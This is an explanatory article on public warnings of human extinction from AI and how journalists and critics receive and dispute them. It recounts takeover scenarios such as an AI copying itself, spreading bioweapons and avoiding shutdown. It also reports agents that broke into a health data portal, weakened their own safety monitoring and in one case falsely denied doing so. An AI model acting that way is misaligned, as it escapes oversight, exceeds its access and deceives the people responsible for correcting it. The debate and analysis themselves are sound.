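# Warnings of human extinction from AI and how the media and critics receive them

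## Who warns of extinction, who objects, and the words they use

Since 2023, some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), along with heads of AI companies, have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Some journalists, academics and politicians repeat the warning, some mock it, and others explain it as salesmanship or a kind of religion. The argument began among philosophers and members of internet forums in the 2000s, before the products that made it famous existed. It reached the general press in 2014 and drew its largest audience in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic.

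### The claim

The warners broadly argue that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system would pursue goals, and nobody yet knows how to make sure these are the goals its makers intend. Work on this problem is called alignment. If alignment fails, they say, people will permanently lose control of a system that can outplan them, deceive them and stop them from switching it off. Even without hating anyone, it could destroy humanity as a side effect of remaking the world for some other purpose, much as humans have wiped out other species. Many warners add that the change could come fast, because AI that does AI research could build better AI, which would do the research better still, a process they call recursive self-improvement.

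In his critical essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) breaks the extinction argument into premises: superintelligence is possible and practical to build, it would be close to all-powerful, it would be hostile by default, only very difficult engineering could align it, current methods can produce it, and today's chatbots are a large step towards it. He rates these from "pretty likely but not proven" down to "very unlikely but not disproven". A person can accept some premises and reject others, which is one reason the debate does not divide neatly into two sides.

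News reports often use "doom" for several different events. Extinction means that every human dies. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems, and it could leave most people alive. Misuse means that people use AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" for all three and treats runaway self-improvement as the worst case. "Existential risk" is also broader than extinction because it includes any permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

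These differences matter when a writer reports what someone believes. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die. He makes a conditional prediction about control but does not predict extinction, since he says only that most people could die. Chivers (2026) quoted him on "irreversible loss of control" under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) went further and listed Jason Wolfe of OpenAI among nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone very soon, although Wolfe had written that he did not know his probabilities "on literal extinction".

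### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often extinction. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term, in a 2009 forum comment, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Different people's estimates are mostly not comparable, because speakers differ on what counts as doom, what period they have in mind, and whether they are assuming that someone builds superintelligence.

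Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction. In 2023, Christiano published several figures rather than a single p(doom): about 20% for an AI takeover, about 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and about 50% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years.

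Journalists can attach the same number to different events. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the same range as Hinton's odds of "AI-driven catastrophe". Axios also points out that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something without precedent, while most people hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

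### The word "doomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the debate over AI. In the 2000s people used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and around 2018 it became the name of a gloomy cartoon character online, a name modeled on "boomer".

According to Landau-Taylor, people who feared extinction from AI first called their cause "AI safety". When others with smaller worries took up the name, the original group switched to "AI alignment", but others adopted that too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to shape the movement, then offered "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone adopted. Their opponents came up with "AI doomers". Many of the people it describes find it somewhat offensive, though a few use it for lack of a better term. This account slightly overstates the retreat from "safety". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an extract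 from a December 2025 feature in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that many of these people still prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety, and "AI safety" remains the usual name for their field of research.

Critics were using the label "doomer" in headlines by the spring of 2023, when Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* applied it to a circle that included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2025 David Sacks, then the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". By 2026 business journalists such as Lichtenberg were using the word as an ordinary noun, and some people in AI safety circles also use it as shorthand, without meaning to mock anyone. It is still a poor description because it covers two groups that the online explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes, people who find extinction plausible enough to make sacrifices to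 prevent it and people who think it highly probable.

Newer terms are aimed at other groups. Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* credits that phrase to Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who used it for AI leaders whose messages frighten the public. Believers in the danger have their own insult, "AI risk deniers", which echoes "climate denial" and appears in the title of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

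### The groups

Hinton and Yudkowsky are the best-known people outside the AI companies who warn of extinction. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely and won a Nobel Prize the next year. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research organisation in Berkeley. Hinton thinks extinction is a serious possibility, while Yudkowsky thinks it is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, have gathered the signatures for most of the famous open letters.

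Other warners work in the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. They include Hubinger, Amodei and the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement refers to a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, but it does not mention extinction. Some warners have moved into or out of the labs. Hinton and Coxon left their companies, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board.

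Researchers of present harms study damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud and misinformation. Their field is often called AI ethics. Prominent among them are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender. Many of them think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. The journalist Brian Merchant has a similar view. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), he rejects the extinction claim outright and argues that what large technology companies are really doing is bad enough.

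AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own camp. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, along with their authors, into the two camps. Some 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. This is good evidence of a division of labour but weaker evidence of a feud over extinction, because their "safety" category includes a great deal of routine engineering, such as making models robust to unfamiliar data. Also, among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both safety and ethics keywords.

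Technical sceptics doubt that AI will be like the systems described in the warnings. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that a superintelligent system would have no built-in desire to preserve itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that current methods will lead to human-level intelligence, but he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. Hamiel (2026) calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said most AI experts believe no scientific evidence supports an imminent danger to humanity, though surveys of researchers show more divided opinion.

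Accelerationists want AI developed faster and see the warnings as an obstacle. The investor Marc Andreessen is the most prominent, and Sacks took the same position in government. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, calls this camp in American politics the "Tech Right". She says it believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects the largest firms and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. She identifies six factions in all, including two kinds of populist, so any shorter list leaves some people out. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls the beliefs behind superintelligence "cult-like" and finds that the accelerationists' promises and the extinction warnings both assume AI will transform everything.

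Politicians do not divide by party on extinction risk. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Ted Cruz, a Republican who has usually argued for light regulation, called the risk "scary as hell" in September 2026. But in 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent human-level AI as a harmful distraction.

### Public warnings, 2014 to 2026

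Some of these statements warn of extinction in so many words, and others of lost control or of carelessness at the labs.

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a machine far more capable than people might come to destroy them.
- December 2014: The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".
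- January 2015: Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who would help to found OpenAI later that year, signed an open letter on the importance of AI safety.
- March 2023: Signatories of a Future of Life Institute letter asked labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.
- May 2023: Hinton left Google and began to speak publicly about the danger.
- May 2023: Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
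- May 2024: Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI on the control of superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- October 2025: Signatories of another Future of Life Institute statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.
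- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril".
- March 2026: Trade unions, Christian groups and AI safety organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI.
- July 2026: Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported.
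- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, according to Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday*.
- 18 November 2026: Public figures accused Anthropic of a reckless race to build AI that can build itself, in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).
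- 23 November 2026: A congresswoman and other critics renewed the call to halt the AI race, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

### Frames and agendas

In the standard account, which the political scientist Robert Entman gave in 1993, a writer frames a subject by making some parts of it more prominent, and so promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Commentators on the warnings of September 2026 framed the problem differently. Futrelle saw it as a dangerous technology that governments should regulate hard. Hamiel thought it lay in the minds of people who work at AI labs. Zhou described a struggle among companies and interest groups over who gets to define safety.

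Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble in response to a disease outbreak. When the options were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, but only 22% did when the same options were described as deaths. News stories about AI rarely differ only in framing. An article about extinction and one about biased hiring software also contain different facts, so readers may react differently to them because they learned different things.

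Agenda-setting is the related idea that news coverage affects which problems people think are important, whatever opinions they form about those problems. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues. The answers matched almost perfectly the emphasis of the news that reached the town, from local papers to national magazines and television. But the news could have been following voters' concerns rather than shaping them, so Shanto Iyengar and colleagues ran experiments, published in 1982. Participants watched a week of newscasts that the researchers had edited to include extra stories on a chosen problem, such as weak national defence. Viewers generally came to rate that problem as more important.

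Legislators follow the news because they have little time, and heavy coverage is a quick guide to what voters may soon ask about. But research on parliaments suggests that the effect of coverage on legislators depends on the issue, and is stronger for speeches and questions than for laws and budgets.

Lichtenberg applies two more ideas to AI. The Overton window, named after the policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of positions a politician can safely hold, and repetition can shift it. An availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, is a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of people who hear a warning is not evidence of whether it is right.

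## Arguments about whether the danger is real

Extinction warnings mostly concern machines that nobody has built, so the two sides argue largely about whether one step in the reasoning follows from another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual case roughly as follows.

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do. King Midas had this trouble when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat.
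2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect the goal from change. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.
3. Recursive self-improvement may soon make the AI far more intelligent than people.
4. When people see that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
5. Because it plans and persuades far better than they do, it will succeed.

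The fifth step ends in a permanent loss of control. Extinction requires a sixth, in which the AI kills everyone or uses up what people need to live. Swoboda and colleagues also examine three objections common in the press and find all three unconvincing. One is the distraction hypothesis, which concerns the effects of the warnings rather than their truth. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral source. But it sets out each premise, so readers can judge the reasoning themselves.

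### The charge of speculation

In a 2024 interview, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The objection assumes that policy should rest on things people can observe, and that the case for extinction risk rests on thought experiments and analogies. If both assumptions are right, governments should not act on the claim.

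Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for AI doom is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show it to be wrong. They write that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world but offer no standard argument for them to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares are open to the charge of unfalsifiability. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they believe an AI weak enough to test safely works "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. If so, years of well-behaved models would provide almost no evidence about the first dangerous one. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp difference.

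Defenders can answer that parts of their case make predictions that people can test much earlier. If instrumental convergence is right, for example, models with a goal should sometimes resist correction long before they are powerful enough to succeed. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Mechanize essay also appeared, objected instead that the essay counted only empirical evidence. This answer is weaker, because a logical argument can still start from false premises, and observation is the usual way to find out whether it does.

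Critics also point to past predictions of disaster that failed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus on population and the Y2K computer bug, and adds that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he says a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. A bad record is a reason to trust the forecaster less, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Also, every past prediction of human extinction must have failed, because otherwise nobody would be alive to check it. Predictions of famines and computer crashes are better test cases, because people would have survived to record the ones that came true.

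The objection that warnings of extinction are speculative is strongest against people who are nearly certain. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, and no argument from analogy can support a figure like that. The objection is much weaker against someone who says only that the danger is too plausible to rule out. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes roughly this view of all forecasts about AI, and in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he calls anyone with more than medium confidence about where things are going "totally crazy".

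### From a hostile AI to the last human

Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus published a reply to Coxon's appearance with the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants the warners nearly everything and then asks how the story ends. His argument runs like this:

1. Suppose that AI wants to take over, that it is superintelligent, and that people fail to unplug it.
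2. Killing every human would still mean winning a war against people everywhere, down to the last survivors.
3. Nobody has explained convincingly how an AI would do that.
4. So there is no good reason to expect it, least of all by 2030.

He writes that he has never seen anyone in the doomer world treat the question "with nuance and sophistication", and that they know nothing about how wars work. Josh Marshall similarly complains in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that most of the insiders know very little about the fields where they expect the fatal event to originate.

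People who warn of extinction have described in some detail how AI could cause it. In a story that takes up three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. In one branch of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI waits until its makers think they have solved alignment. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, sets them off with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds this absurd, and quotes the passage under the heading "Really? Really?" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Marcus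 calls Sable's story the best such attempt he knows of, but thinks it is weak.

The warners' main answer is that they can predict humanity would lose to a superintelligence without predicting how. An amateur playing the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing, but could predict the winning moves only if they played as well as Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, whose weapons the riders could not have imagined. This is also why mocking a particular story of extinction proves little. Any one detailed story is improbable, because so many details have to come true together, but the AI would need only one of many routes to work.

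This is a good reply to the demand for a blueprint, but it relies heavily on the comparison with chess. Stockfish has beaten people in countless games, but both sides start with equal forces and nothing outside the game can affect the result. If Stockfish started with only a king and a pawn, a competent club player would beat it. Kraus similarly writes of AI that intelligence is not the same as power. People could strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past by guarding the model's files better, tightening security at biology laboratories, or using cheap AI models to read everything a stronger one writes. Inventing new weapons may take slow physical experiments, however clever the inventor is. There could also be billions of other capable AI agents that might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents could just as well cooperate with each other and leave people out.

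The chess analogy also leaves out the sixth step, that everyone dies. A game often ends with many of the loser's pieces still on the board, so knowing who will lose doesn't tell us that they will all die. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but whether extinction would follow "is more controversial". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would, because an AI with strange goals would see little use in keeping people around and would want the planet's surface for something else. That is possible, but it is a further claim about what the AI would want, and the chess argument doesn't support it.

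Marcus is right that nobody has shown extinction to be the likely result, and his deadline of 2030 makes his case stronger. His case against loss of control is weaker, because that could happen without a war that kills everyone. He does not reject the whole subject. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* he advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

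### Chances to step in

In *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book, Pinker proposed a simple way to deal with a malevolent and tamper-proof computer: "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues treat this as the shortest version of what they call the checkpoints for intervention argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off.
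2. At each checkpoint people have a chance to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the disaster.

In a 2023 essay, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues stress the second and third checkpoints. They write that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, much as people want to preserve the plants that make oxygen. Until machines can run the entire economy, they argue, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, relied on the last checkpoint when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

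Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoint before someone builds a superintelligence from those that come after, and they have little faith in the later ones. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into a weapons facility without anyone granting it access. It would expect people to try to switch it off, so it would already have copied itself elsewhere or made itself part of power grids and banks that nobody dares to shut down. All this follows if superintelligence means being far better than people at nearly everything, including manipulation and hacking. But sceptics doubt that being clever would give a machine these powers, and a definition cannot settle that. The reply also does not fully answer Richards, because an AI with plenty of money and many copies would still need someone to make new chips. It might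 wait until robots could make them, so the automated economy is a real checkpoint, though people might pass it gladly because it made them rich.

The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn of extinction, also advise against building one. This checkpoint works only if people recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and everyone who could build one holds back. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both conditions. New models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, researchers understand little of how the models work inside, and companies under competitive pressure have a motive to play down the danger. No lab paused after the 2023 letter, and more than three years later lab staff were asking the US government for a way to slow down.

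The argument therefore shows that people could prevent a catastrophe, not that they will. It will reassure someone who thinks governments and companies usually act in time, but someone who doesn't can accept every premise and still be afraid.

A related argument in the same paper starts from human frailty, the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, carelessness, greed and bad rules. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only when someone designs it badly, trusts it too much or misuses it. Society already has reasons to reduce these failings, and doing so would also reduce any risk of extinction, so there is little need to spend much on studying takeover by superintelligence.

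Swoboda and colleagues reply with a dilemma. Many research groups might each publish something harmless, with results that are dangerous only in combination. If nobody was at fault, disaster does not require frailty and the first premise fails. If failing to foresee the combination counts as frailty, then every technological accident comes from frailty, and the advice to reduce it does not help anyone decide what to do. Working out which failings matter most may require studying how a takeover could happen. They add that people learned to make most technologies safe through repeated accidents, but may get only one chance with a superintelligence. The frailty argument supports better regulation and more careful companies, but it does not show that these would be enough.

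### What today's systems can do

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) argues that today's AI systems cannot take over because they lack what a takeover would require: much better long-term planning, the ability to hide their actions and evade oversight, access to real-world systems, and resistance to being shut down. It cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment written for governments, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

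Hardly anyone who warns of extinction disputes that current AI lacks the abilities to cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no existing system worries them. The argument counts against their warning only if the missing abilities are a long way off, and that looks less likely at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier. When Kraus reviewed their book in December 2025, he noted that Sable, its fictional AI, could solve the Riemann hypothesis, which he called arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Buterin illustrates the change by comparing the chatbots of 2024 with that proof.

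Some recent incidents involve abilities that are on Axios' list, though mathematical ability is not. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

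Sceptics read such incidents differently. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes the Medicare breach as proof that the real danger from AI is mundane, and thinks the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviews a computer scientist who also disputes what the rogue agents show. The breach and the two monitoring cases do show agents reaching systems they should not have reached and interfering with the people watching them. Two of the items on Axios' list are therefore no longer wholly missing, although the behaviour was patchy and OpenAI found it. But none of these incidents shows an AI following a long plan of its own, let alone one that ends in power over people.

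The year's events also fit poorly with the Sable story. In the book, nobody seriously tests Sable, and when it starts a plague, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus thought this implausible for a world with such capable machines. By the time a real AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, newspapers were covering rogue agents and senators were talking about extinction. On the other hand, Australia's government didn't learn of the June breach until September.

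### Who has to prove what

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation, which is a form of the marketing argument.

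In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that *Nature*'s editors ignored a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Extinction is about as disastrous as a failure can be, so setting it aside requires very strong grounds for thinking it extremely improbable. Leading AI researchers disagree about how probable it is, and the editors could not have had the expertise to overrule the worried ones with the certainty required. Price says he is not taking a side on whether AI will kill anyone.

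Other institutions already shift the burden of proof in this way. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

Price's longest example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. As a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, Price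 suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which is roughly 1 in 10 million flights.

Price has the stronger argument about whether to dismiss the warnings. If the experts are split, an editor who has no special evidence should not call one side fearmongers. But he shows only that the danger deserves attention, and banning something requires a stronger case than studying it. A ban has drawbacks, such as delaying medicines that AI might help to discover, and those who propose one have to show that it would work. *Nature*'s editors also complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Price answers that society can attend to both, and that any sensible system of regulation will have to, but he offers no data on whether society does.

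### Sums with uncertain numbers

Price's rule is close to a calculation that warners often make. The expected number of deaths from a risk is its probability multiplied by the number of people who would die. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000,

which is about as many people as died in the Second World War. Even at Price's aviation standard of 1 in 10 million, the answer is 800. A person can thus think extinction very unlikely and still rank it among the gravest problems in the world.

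One objection is that the 1% is made up, since there is no record of other civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate the odds. Hinton, who gives odds himself, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Marshall compares the estimates to late-night talk in a student dormitory. Pinker calls them "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The estimates also vary widely. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts p(doom) at 99.99%, while LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Depending on the estimate used, the formula gives anything from nearly 8 billion expected deaths to a number small enough to ignore.

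Price replies that rough probabilities are normal in risk management and unavoidable, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA also had no large trials of how seals behave when frozen. Someone who says the risk from AI is too small to bother with is also relying on an estimate, which is no better founded than the others.

Price also considers an objection called Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous harm always count, a stranger could demand your wallet by threatening a catastrophe large enough to outweigh any doubt that he could cause it. Price thinks this is a fair worry in general but does not apply to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human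 power. The survey does separate the warning from the mugger's threat, since it shows that many informed people are worried, but it does not show that they have a reliable way of arriving at 10%.

The calculation is useful only for showing that "probably not" is a poor reason to ignore a danger of this size. Its result can change a thousandfold depending on the guess used, so it is almost no help in deciding how much money to spend or which of two policies is better.

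An exchange in late 2026 suggests that the exact probability of extinction may matter less than the heated debate implies. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable". Robbins, who judges the dispute in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that both men think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and do not want it banned.

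### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out exactly what people this far apart on the odds disagree about, given that they agree on so much else. Their study, *Why They Disagree*, first released in 2025, used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features interviews with many guests from science and technology.

Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises behind them, and a third model merged the results. The models also added unstated premises that the arguments needed. They classified every premise as a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The process produced 1,943 conclusions. Of the 209 about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

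The researchers then paired every pessimistic argument about existential risk with every optimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers used the models to look for the root disagreements in these pairs, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. Some types of premise are more common than others, so the researchers compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises.

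| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagree mainly about what will happen and what would cause it. They disagree much less than one would expect about present facts or about what is good.

One of the pairs matches LeCun with Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He also likens it to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century, with no second chance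 after a mistake. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether friendly AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether past countermeasures are any guide when a single failure could be final.

Among all the speakers, pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Optimists most often said that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and some added that AI lacks dangerous drives because it comes from engineering rather than evolution. Koçak and colleagues describe this as a dispute over whether AI is an artefact its makers can anticipate or a process they cannot fully foresee. Guests debating AI companions also disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small to be sure that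 the debate follows a different pattern.

The study covers the arguments of one podcast's guests, who may not resemble the wider public or the critics who never appear on it. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests the extraction was reliable but is weaker evidence that the models sorted the disagreements well. The question itself may partly explain why values played a small role. Nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so values are more likely to divide people over how much risk to accept in exchange for AI's benefits than over whether the danger is real. Still, an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months also concluded that they disagreed about forecasts and causes rather than morals, and very few of them changed their minds.

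## Arguments about motives, and the money behind each side

People who cannot judge the forecasts often look at who is making them. When Hubinger backed Coxon's warning in September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing. Neither explanation of his motives would show whether he was right.

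Motives do affect how much a warning should count. Testimony is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. As a formula:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

In an invented example, a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The listener thinks lab engineers would speak up 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. A warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the engineers have something to sell and would issue the warning 90% of the time either way, the listener stays at 10%. A bad motive can make testimony worthless, but it doesn't turn the testimony into evidence of safety or weaken an argument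 that listeners can check for themselves. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from people who would lose money if governments slowed AI down.

### Warnings as advertising

The marketing argument holds that extinction warnings serve AI companies by making their products look powerful. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He reasons that companies with enormous valuations have to be selling something very powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that the risk could also be real.

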